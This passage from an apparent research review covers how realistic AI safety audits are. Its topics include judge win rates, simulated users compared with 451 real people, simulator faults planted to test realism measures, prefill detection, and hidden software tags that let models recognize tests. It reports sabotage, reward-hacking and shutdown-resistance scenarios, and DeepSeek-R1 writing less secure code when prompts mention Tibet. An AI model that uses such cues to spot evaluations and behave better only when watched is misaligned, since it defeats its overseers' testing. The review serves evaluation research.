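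If a real high-stakes request would make a model suspect a test, a faithful simulation of that request should too, so suspicion caused by the task itself isn't necessarily a flaw in the test. Souly and colleagues argue that such suspicion would do little damage if tests and deployment had the same mix of tasks. A test set full of sabotage opportunities doesn't meet that condition. Still, UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment. It recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

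Newer models find environmental clues that older ones missed. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) also held the task fixed, by starting audits with the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions. They tried two methods, running the target inside a coding assistant's actual software and automatically refining the auditor's actions. When Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged their own audits, neither method alone raised the win rate to 20%. Across Petri's standard scenarios, the win rate without either method was 10% for Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

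A test can also start from a real conversation and keep its structure. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. The continued sessions had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits of the same scenarios built from scratch. However, part of each continued transcript was real, so the judge had less invented material to find fault with, and the comparison used only ten source sessions.

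### Whether more realistic tests change behavior

The library of real material made no significant difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 reward-hacked. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, reward-hacked slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but with wide error bars. Neither result rules out a sizable effect. If about 30% of audits led to reward hacking, the difference between two sets of 50 audits would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. The win rate was 32.8%, so the judge still recognized the test about two-thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

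Gram, a similar auditing tool for agents built on Google's Gemini models, produced a different result. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. This doesn't establish that realism alone makes models behave better, because a target that receives fewer nudges would probably misbehave less even in an unconvincing environment.

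Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, reran the five reward-hacking briefs on newer models, with and without the library. The library clearly lowered reward-hacking scores on a 1-to-10 scale for three of four combinations of auditor and target. Scores from the original study's yes/no grader moved in the same direction, but not significantly. The original null result may therefore be partly due to a grader that couldn't record differences of degree.

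Slater and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lower scores. The target may behave better when a scenario seems real, or a fixed codebase may limit the auditor's freedom to construct a strong temptation. Petri 2.0 suggests a third explanation, that the target may miss the opportunity to misbehave. Its realism changes left the rate of misbehavior broadly similar for most targets, but several took less initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the planted opportunities, which now came later and among more mundane material. Lim and Neo had the same problem in a scenario about borrowing a colleague's login credentials, where the target in some audits never ran a command that would have revealed them.

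Testers could check for missed opportunities by counting only the audits in which the target encountered an opportunity to misbehave. Suppose misbehavior falls from 20 audits in 100 to 5 in 100 after a tester makes the scenarios more realistic. If the target encountered an opportunity in 80 of the first hundred audits and 20 of the second, it misbehaved in a quarter of those audits both times.

The auditor's background reading can also have a large effect. When Slater and colleagues gave it transcripts from a related benchmark and its abstract, the average reward-hacking score for one combination of models rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Across the four combinations, the abstract alone produced most of the increase.

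### How much the judge's choice reveals

A win rate also depends on the order in which the judge reads the two transcripts. In one experiment, researchers made ten Petri audits, half about resisting shutdown and half about tampering with monitoring. They compared each with ten real WildChat conversations, in both orders. The audits won more often when they came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 described the same transcript as a constructed test when it came first and as genuine work when it came second.

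Showing every pair in both orders keeps position from favoring either transcript, but the average win rate can still be misleading. A judge that always chose the second transcript would give every test a win rate of 50%, the same as a perfect imitation. If a judge instead picks the second transcript regardless of content in 40% of pairs and identifies the test correctly in the rest, the test never wins when it comes first and wins 40% of the time when it comes second. Its average win rate of 20% is then entirely due to order.

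On this simple model, the win rate due to order is half the difference between the win rates in the two positions. That would be 15% to 22% for Sonnet 4.5 and about 4% for Opus 4.5. The actual win rates, averaged over both orders, were 28% to 45% for Sonnet and 4.4% to 7% for Opus, so order could account for about half of Sonnet's win rate and most of Opus's.

The same judges also rated each transcript on its own, from 0 to 10. No audit had a higher average rating than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. Sonnet 4.5 could apparently separate the two groups perfectly when it read one transcript at a time, but when it compared pairs, it chose wrongly in 28% to 45% of them. A target in deployment also sees one conversation at a time, so the pairwise figure may make a test look harder to detect than it is.

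These problems probably don't explain the rise from 4.6% to 32.8% in the coding study, because the same judge scored both sets of audits, but they make the 32.8% hard to interpret. The order effect also appeared when the researchers built their shutdown and monitoring audits from the library of real material. In a small trial of 50 comparisons, Opus 4.5 recognized every one of those audits, even in the position that usually favored them.

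Judges also rate some kinds of real conversation as less realistic than others. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 ranked harmful WildChat conversations as the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions as the most realistic. A perfect simulation of a harmful conversation would therefore score below 50% against a mixed set. It is fairer to compare the simulation with real conversations of the same kind, much as Lim and Neo compared their continuations with the original sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias, so changing the judge can change which scenarios seem unrealistic.

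More capable judges are also harder to fool. In one set of audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, each target model judged its own transcripts. Without realism improvements, the win rate was 66% for Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. A tester who relied on Haiku 4.5 would have concluded that the audits looked more realistic than actual conversations.

The sets of real transcripts are small as well. Kissane and colleagues used 25 coding sessions, all from one person, and a mixed set of 30 transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 20 WildChat conversations for their main results. Repeating the comparisons makes the average more stable but doesn't make one programmer's work representative. If that work is all routine, the judge can identify the test by picking the higher-stakes transcript, without noticing any flaw in the simulation. The coding-assistant company could avoid this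 by comparing each synthetic project with real ones with similar stakes, but its 400 logs may contain only a few such projects.

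## Simulated users compared with real people

A simulated user can sound real and still be much easier to help than most people. To find out whether this matters, two research groups gave people and simulated users the same tasks and compared the conversations and results. Others compared large sets of real and simulated conversations, or put known faults into simulated users to see whether realism checks would detect them.

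### 451 people in the customer's role

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a public test of customer service agents with 165 airline and retail tasks. Normally, a language model plays a customer who wants to do something like change a flight or return an air purifier, and the agent helps by looking up and editing records. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer instead, in three separate groups that each covered all the tasks. They also ran 31 language models as simulated customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

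An index from 0 to 100 measures how closely each simulator resembled people by averaging six scores. Four cover behavior: customers' writing style, how much information they give and when, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react when things go wrong. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it afterward.

Each behavioral score is itself an average over several features. If a feature has the value *M* among simulated customers and *H* among people, its score is

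100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's messages, which gives a politeness score of about 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so 92.7 is a more realistic target than 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 came fairly close to people in how it reacted to problems (87.6 against 93.5), but scored only 45.1 for writing style (against 87.4).

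People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish the task, and GPT-4o needed three. Simulators in general were more uniformly polite than people and gave more specific details early on.

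Simulated users also seemed slower to object. When the agent pulled up the wrong reservation, one person repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologized and suggested something else the agent could do. The evidence for this difference is weaker. The index counts certain words, such as "useless" for an accusation or "instead" for a change of plan, anywhere in the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues didn't check whether the agent had just made a mistake, and they chose the example conversations to illustrate the pattern.

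The behavioral scores compare averages. A simulator whose customers were all polite in 15.3% of their messages would therefore get a perfect score for politeness, even if half of real customers were polite in 30.6% of their messages and the other half in none.

The human data also has limits. The participants were paid to play a role, and someone who has really lost a suitcase may behave differently. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen out poor-quality conversations, and in a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject unusual conversations, the human data would lack some of the rare cases that simulators are most likely to miss.

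### Whether the agent's results change

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode," in which the simulated customers supply everything the agent needs and tolerate its errors.

Four smaller models trained to imitate users or sound human produced lower success rates than real people did. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to more realistic behavior. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate by being too cooperative in some conversations and too confused in others.

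A simulated user that writes more like a person doesn't always bring the agent's success rate closer to its rate with real people. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for writing style, but the agent's success rate with it differed from the rate with real people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across five bands of task difficulty. Groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. Qwen3-235B wrote much more like a person, with a style score of 60.8, but the difference in success rate was 11.7 points. For a test that only measures whether an agent completes the task, GPT-4o might be the better choice.

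Telling a simulator to act more like a person can also backfire. In a trial on 50 tasks, researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But it expressed doubt in 13% of messages, up from 7%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap in the agent's success rate grew from 18 points to 29.

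An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, with four different models as the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

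They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks came from six levels of difficulty, based on how many times out of five the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. Averaged over the six levels, the simulated success rate is 50% by design, and the rate with participants in the United States was fairly close, at 45.2%. Within individual levels, however, the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on those it had completed three times out of five.

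Part of the first difference is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may have failed at first only through bad luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the retail tasks, so the 60% would, if anything, have tended to rise on a second try with the same kind of customer. However, each level contained only three tasks.

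The human results also differed by dialect, so a simulator had no single result to match. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the US participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the human results by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

The simulated and human conversations were similar in number of turns, number of agent actions and words per turn, which a tester might check first. But the conversations failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures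 might focus too much on the agent's own errors and too little on helping it cope with a confused customer.

### How the choice of features changes the verdict

A simulator can look close to people or far from them depending on what the tester compares. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, which tested 24 simulators on coding and writing conversations. Its method for coding works as follows:

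1. Take 5,000 real coding conversations from WildChat. Have a language model write down what each user wanted, then have the simulator pursue the same goal with an AI assistant.
2. For every real and simulated conversation, have a language model describe how the user behaved, such as how they made requests, responded to the assistant and revealed background information. Tell it to leave out the subject of the conversation.
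3. Turn each description into an embedding, so that similar behavior gives nearby points.
4. Pool the real and simulated points and sort them into 500 clusters. The sorting method, *k*-means, assigns each point to the nearest of 500 centers, moves each center to the middle of its cluster, and repeats.
5. Calculate what share of the real conversations and what share of the simulated ones fall into each cluster.

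The last step gives two lists of 500 shares, *P* for real users and *Q* for simulated ones. The study compares them using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This takes the average of the two lists, *M*, and measures how far each list is from it:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the medical example. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 if real and simulated users never fall into the same cluster.

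On coding, the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246 from real users. With only two clusters, terse users and chatty ones, the divergence would be about 0.25 if 84% of real users were terse but only 16% of simulated users were.

Two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028, which is mostly noise, because with 500 clusters and 5,000 conversations on each side, two random samples from the same population would differ by about 0.025. The gap between simulated and real users was larger for writing, where the best simulator, UserLM-8b, scored 0.411, compared with 0.020 between real users. UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, so it may have seen some of the same conversations.

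The researchers also compared the raw text of the conversations, without the descriptions. On coding, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.042 on raw text, which looks like a near match, but 0.427 with the descriptions. The order of the simulators also changed. Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on raw text (0.042 against 0.059) and much worse on behavior (0.427 against 0.246).

Raw text probably gives low scores because each simulated user has the same goal as a real one. Two conversations about a Python sorting function will resemble each other, however differently the users behave. This doesn't always hide the gap, since raw-text scores on writing ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. The study doesn't report a raw-text score comparing two sets of real users, so it's hard to say exactly how good 0.042 is.

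The divergence also depends on which aspect of behavior is measured. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, it was 0.126 for the way users made requests and 0.550 for communication style. The simulator might therefore be acceptable to a tester interested only in requests, but probably not to one interested in style.

Another model, HumanLM-opinion, scored 0.247 on this measure of coding behavior, doing about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the customer service study, it scored 46.9 out of 100, well below DeepSeek-V3.1's 76.0. The two results don't contradict each other because the tasks were different, but you couldn't have predicted either score well from the other.

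The behavior descriptions may not be the right features to check. They deliberately leave out the conversation's subject, which may well affect how a model under test responds. They also depend on the model that writes them. When 15 people saw sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, they picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This shows that the clusters group similar descriptions together, but the participants didn't see the conversations, so they couldn't judge whether the descriptions were accurate.

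Even the simulators with the best scores produce users who are easy to tell apart from real ones. A simple classifier using the same embeddings distinguished the coding users simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro from real ones 96% of the time. Across all the simulators and both tasks, its accuracy ranged from 91% to 99.6%.

Testers sometimes run several simulators to check that a result doesn't depend on just one, but this is less reassuring if the simulators share the same habits. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, far less than the gap between any simulator and real users. Mixing two simulators with different habits can help, but only slightly. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the coding score from 0.246 to 0.226.

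### Ten planted faults

All of these studies use a realism measure to judge simulators. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (November 2026) instead used simulators with known faults to test such measures, in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*.

The simulations started from real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent to make things such as web apps, games and images. For each session, a language model wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements, writing style and reasons to stop. A simulator then replayed the session with a newly assigned agent. It sent the user's real first message, then followed the profile while reacting to what the new agent did.

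The researchers ran each session at least twice with the same agent, opening message and files. One run was a control with the normal simulator. In the other, they planted a single fault, for example by telling the simulated user to approve broken work. For each pair *i*, they subtracted the faulty run's score on some realism measure from the control's:

*d*ᵢ = *s*(controlᵢ) − *s*(faultyᵢ)

Pairing makes small effects easier to see. Suppose the control and faulty runs score 60 and 55 on a difficult project, and 90 and 84 on an easy one. If the researchers compared unrelated runs, the difference of about 30 points between projects could hide the effect of the fault. Comparing the runs within each pair shows that the fault lowers the score by 5 or 6 points.

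A measure detected a fault if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average difference was above zero. Some measures score whole groups of users, so the researchers also drew 100 sessions at a time, scored the control and faulty versions of each group, and repeated this 200 times. With this method, a measure detected a fault if the faulty group scored lower in at least about 97.5% of the draws. A suite of measures detected a fault if any of its measures did so by either method.

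The comparison uses adapted versions of three existing suites. SimulatorArena rates how closely simulated users match real ones in writing and interaction, as well as the quality of the work. VISTA checks whether simulated users stay consistent with their profile, goal and knowledge. SWE-Together checks whether simulated users make the original user's requests and measures how often they correct the agent.

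| Planted fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises its work | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Keeps complaining, even about good work | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | Detected | Missed | Missed |
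| Early stop | Leaves after about half the usual number of turns | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Early disclosure | States every requirement in the first two messages | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Changed goal | Asks for a different product after the first message | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Dropped requirements | Loses the requirements listed in the profile | Missed | Missed | Detected |
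| Changed style | Writes very formally, for example, or very tersely | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Debugging help | Diagnoses problems and suggests fixes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Changed language | Switches to another language after the first message | Detected | Detected | Missed |

The three suites detected six, five and six of the ten faults. A tester who ran all three would have caught every fault except favoritism.

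Favoritism is hard to spot because each conversation can look realistic on its own, since some real users are lenient. A tester can only see that a simulated user is lenient with one agent and not with the others by comparing agents, because the fault is in the relationship between two features, leniency and the agent being tested. If the coding-assistant company used such a simulator to choose between two models, it could pick the worse one because the simulated users were more lenient with it.

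The suites failed in a different way when users approved broken work. SimulatorArena counts as detecting this fault because its rating of the users' writing fell slightly. But its rating of the interaction rose by about one point, and its combined score was higher for the faulty run in roughly two-thirds of pairs. The other two suites' combined scores were also usually higher for the faulty runs. In comparisons of whole groups of users, all three combined scores were almost always higher for groups that approved broken work than for normal groups.

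This is partly because the suites give higher scores to smooth conversations. SWE-Together's score, for instance, goes up when the user makes fewer corrections, and a user who approves everything makes few. Filtering simulated conversations by these scores would therefore keep the ones with the least useful feedback.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tried the behavioral part of the index from the 451-person study. Even when every user in a group had the fault, the index barely distinguished faulty groups from normal ones. It scored between 0.55 and 0.61 on five faults, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

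People did little better when they tried to pick the faulty run from a pair. They were right 56% of the time, and 53% of the time when the fault was favoritism. They recognized even an obvious fault, a change of language, only 68% of the time. The raters may not have understood the task well, so careful readers might do better.

### A realistic group with the wrong goals

Many of the measures in this section describe a group of users, but a tester can also check whether each simulated user is faithful to the particular person it represents. A simulation can match the group while misrepresenting every person in it. If the coding-assistant company simulated its 400 real users but gave each one another user's goal, the proportion of users with each goal would stay the same, but the simulated user in every session would have the wrong goal.

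In one example of the changed-goal fault, the real user wanted a court petition, but the simulated user asks for a report analyzing the case. The simulated user still requests changes, reports mistakes and eventually approves the work, as the real one did. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a new suite that includes a group measure of how often users do each of these things. That measure scored the normal group above the changed-goal group in only 30% of draws. The suite's measure of individual goals, averaged over the same groups, scored the normal group higher in every draw.

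Group measures can improve when a fault appears. Cutting sessions short raised the same group measure by 18 points out of 100, even though the simulated users then left before inspecting the work. The normal simulator tended to talk longer than real users do, so stopping it early made the average session more realistic.

The researchers later used their suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to simulate users, tied for second place for resembling real users as a group, with 82 out of 100, but came last for faithfulness to individual users, with 61. The researchers also used each simulator's feedback to rank nine agents, and MIMESIS-9B's ranking matched the one based on real users least well. SimulatorArena's simulator matched it best, despite placing fourth for group resemblance. It put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users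 did, compared with 26 for the simulator with the best overall score, so the lead is small.

In the company's test of the deletion rule, a mistake in a single history could change what the result means, and no average over 400 histories would reveal it. For example, a simulated user might forget the rule and tell the assistant at turn 120 to delete whatever it likes. If the assistant then deleted a file at turn 201 without asking, the test would record a failure even though the assistant had followed its latest instructions.

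A group of simulated users would be realistic if each one were perfectly faithful to a real user and those real users were a fair sample. Faithfulness to individuals is therefore the stronger requirement, but it's also harder to judge. In one normal replay, the real and simulated users both asked for help choosing a topic for a YouTube channel, but the real user settled on alternate history while the simulated user chose strange behavior on the internet.

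VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping to the goal, but the new suite recorded a major departure from it. Both results seem defensible. The user had asked for ideas, the two agents may have suggested different ones, and a real person might have chosen differently the second time.

### What detecting all ten faults can show

The new suite detected all ten planted faults, so one could argue that the earlier suites were just incomplete and that a tester with better measures can trust the result. For example, a measure that compares rankings of agents detected favoritism, which the other suites missed. Once researchers know about a fault, they can often find a feature that reveals it.

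However, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues designed the suite after seeing which of the ten faults the others missed, then tested it on the same ten. A fairer test would use faults that someone else chose and kept secret until the suite was finished. Some detections were also narrow. Favoritism lowered the suite's measure of agreement between rankings by 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. SimulatorArena's own measure fell by 0.03, but its confidence interval reached zero, so this counted as a miss.

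Detecting faults was also easier in this experiment than it is for a company. The researchers had a normal version of every faulty session, and they averaged over hundreds of pairs. A company has one batch of synthetic histories and no fault-free copy to compare it with. When the researchers used their best measure to sort single sessions, it scored 0.62 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. A threshold strict enough to exclude 95% of the faulty sessions would also have excluded 90% of the normal ones.

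The same measure was much better at telling faulty sessions from real ones, scoring 0.90. It seems to respond more to whether a user is simulated than to whether the simulation has one of these faults.

A fault may also affect only some of the users in a batch. The suite's group measure always ranked the normal group higher when every simulated user in the other group approved broken work, but only 17% of the time when half of them did. The normal simulator probably complains more than real users do, so adding some users who never complain brings the average closer to the real one, and it overshoots only when everyone approves.

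The paired design measures how much worse a faulty run is than a normal one, so it also misses any problem that both runs share. Even the normal simulator has many problems. Its users included code in their messages about three and a half times as often as real users did. In one pair of normal replays, the simulated user asked for a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the images and the other delivered only instructions for generating them, but the simulated user called both results perfect.

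Finally, the researchers could plant only faults they could describe. They took the ten from earlier papers, from problems they had noticed in their own replays, and from basic errors that any measure ought to catch. Even if they had picked the ten at random from all possible faults, detecting all ten would be consistent with a suite that misses about a quarter of possible faults. They didn't pick at random, and a fault that nobody has thought of is less likely both to appear in such a test and to have a measure that would catch it.

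## Cues that no one thought to check

A realism check can compare only the features that someone has thought to measure. In two cases, researchers found signs that a model was responding to a feature most testers would not think to measure. One was a string of characters that test software added to messages but did not display. The other, for which the evidence is weaker, was the name of a region in a request for code.

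### Inserted answers

A synthetic history of a long project includes the assistant's replies. The coding-assistant company's generator writes 200 of them, and the new model receives them as if they were its own. Text inserted this way is called a prefill. Testers use prefills to put a model straight into a rare situation, such as being halfway through an act of sabotage.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when someone has inserted text on their side of a conversation. A model might object to an inserted answer simply because the answer is harmful or out of character, so the researchers used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions in seven wordings each, and for each model the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way all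 seven times. That left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

They inserted text in three ways:

- Altered reasoning is the start of a train of thought that leans toward one option and stops mid-sentence. The researchers couldn't edit Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so they put the text in a visible block marked as thinking.
- A started answer is the first 25 words or so of a reply, which the model then has to continue.
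- An earlier answer is a complete reply from a previous turn, after which the user asks for one final choice.

In the main experiment, the model under test had written these insertions itself when instructed to in a separate session. Some supported the option it normally preferred, and some supported the other option.

The researchers measured detection and resistance. A model detects an insertion if, when asked afterward, it says that some of its earlier text was not its own. It resists if its final choice doesn't follow the insertion. For example, a model that prefers indie games resists an insertion praising blockbusters if it still chooses indie games, whether or not it noticed anything odd.

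Detection is scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions the model flags and the share of untouched replies it accepts as its own. Guessing gives 50%. With altered reasoning that opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. It never flagged an untouched reply, so it must have flagged about 35% of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions.

Whether models detected the insertion was almost unrelated to whether they resisted it, with a correlation of 0.08 across all models, methods and directions. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting the insertion in 25% of trials and detected it but followed it anyway in 11%. With a started answer, those rates were 12% and 28%.

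Detection depended mainly on style, at least in Claude models. Having other models reword the insertions without changing the argument multiplied the odds of detection by about 5 for Opus 4.5 and 23 for Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Rewording had little effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the insertion opposed the model's preference. Opposition multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32 in the eight models tested. Part of that effect follows from the definition of resistance, because a model that ignores the insertion and gives its usual answer counts as resisting only when the insertion argued for the other option.

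A tester who corrects the style of a synthetic history may stop the model from flagging it without changing the model's behavior much. When Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions using examples of its own normal replies as a guide, its detection of altered reasoning fell from 34% to 6%, but its resistance fell by less.

It is also hard to guess which styles a given model will notice. In another trial, the researchers rewrote the insertions in three absurd styles and counted how often each model flagged them:

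| Model | Pirate dialect | All capitals | Cute internet speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 19.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 55.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

A tester who tried only capital letters would have concluded that style doesn't affect Gemma 3 27B's behavior. Wang and colleagues caution that such extreme styles may lead a model to role-play, so these rates aren't comparable with the main results.

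Recognition was more common in a test closer to real safety work. The researchers used 500 synthetic transcripts of AI agents doing things like sabotaging research. Another model had judged these transcripts realistic enough. When asked about the agent's earlier messages, Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. There were no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving this badly for comparison, so some of the denials may have been a response to the bad behavior rather than to signs that the messages had been inserted.

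### Tags that the transcript viewer did not show

The researchers also asked models about harmless transcripts, including software repairs and casual chats, some produced by the model itself and others by another model. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80.0% on software repairs and 52.3% on chats, while GPT-5.2's was 41.0% on software repairs and 74.0% on chats.

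Some of these results depended on Inspect, UK AISI's software for running tests, which had altered some of the messages:

1. When GPT-5.2 replied through one of OpenAI's interfaces, the server gave each message an identification code. Inspect stored the code in a hidden field attached to the message.
2. Inspect saved this field with the conversation and restored it when the researchers loaded the conversation again to show it to another model.
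3. Some connections to models carry only plain text. For these, Inspect turned the hidden field into a long string of letters and digits, wrapped it in a tag labeled as internal content, and added it to the end of the message.

The receiving model got the tag as part of the conversation, but Inspect's transcript viewer didn't display it, so a person checking the conversation there would have seen nothing unusual. The researchers confirmed this by examining the raw data sent to the models and asking Inspect's lead developer.

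In one of these conversations, an agent had just sent an email for the user. Opus 4.5 correctly answered that it had not written the earlier messages and cited the tag as evidence: "I would not insert hidden tracking data into my responses to users."

The researchers then compared results with and without the tags. On casual chats, Opus 4.5 attributed the messages to another source 34% of the time with the tags and 10% without them. On software repairs, the rate was 43% with the tags and 51% without, but the difference was only four transcripts out of 47, which could easily be chance. On harmless agent tasks, the rate barely changed. If the researchers had not removed the tags, they might have concluded that Opus 4.5 was fairly good at recognizing GPT-5.2's writing in chats, when it was mostly recognizing a tag.

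Realism checks usually compare features such as length, tone or the number of tool errors, none of which would have revealed this difference. Human reviewers and an embedding comparison of the text in the viewer would also have missed it. A judge model might have noticed the tags, but only if it received the raw messages. Once the researchers knew about the tags, removing them was easy. The coding-assistant company could have a similar problem if its synthetic histories pass through test software that its real conversations do not.

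Success was another unexpected cue. Some models were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it remembered "the whole thinking process."

### Recognition without a question

A model can also react to the difference between its own text and another model's without anyone asking about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through the model's predictions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability *p* to every possible next token. Entropy measures how uncertain it is:

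*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is zero if the model is sure of the next token and about 0.69 if it is torn equally between two.

Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 among models with around 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and close to zero among those with about 2 billion. A base model showed no gap.

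Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal that tracks how unexpected the latest token was, given the model's own prediction. When they changed this signal, the uncertainty of the next prediction changed too. A model's own text rarely contains tokens to which it assigned low probability, so a history it wrote tends to keep its uncertainty low.

Two conversation histories could match on every feature a person would think to list, and the company's new model could still be less certain after one of them because a different model wrote the assistant's replies. The study measured uncertainty, not safety-related behavior, so it doesn't show whether this would affect how often the model deletes files without asking.

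### DeepSeek-R1 and the mention of Tibet

A single detail in a request may also change what a model does. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CrowdStrike advertises its security products on the same page as the results.

Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers added details to this prompt that had nothing to do with the task, such as that the code was for a cybersecurity company or that the customer was based in Taiwan. They tried 121 wordings and ran every task five times with each, which gave 250 outputs per wording and 30,250 in total.

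A language model graded each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 programs that a person had also graded.

CrowdStrike reports that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable when the prompt had no added detail, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code.

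The 8.2-point increase combines two changes, because the baseline mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. Tom's Hardware reported earlier figures from the same company, in which 22.8% of programs for industrial control systems were flawed when the prompt named no group or place. If the figures are comparable, the control system accounts for 3.8 points of the increase and Tibet for the other 4.4.

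Chance could also explain some of it. If all the outputs were independent, a difference between two sets of 250 would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Using the same tasks in both sets probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But CrowdStrike had 120 wordings to compare with the baseline, and at the usual 5% standard, about six would look significant even if none had any effect.

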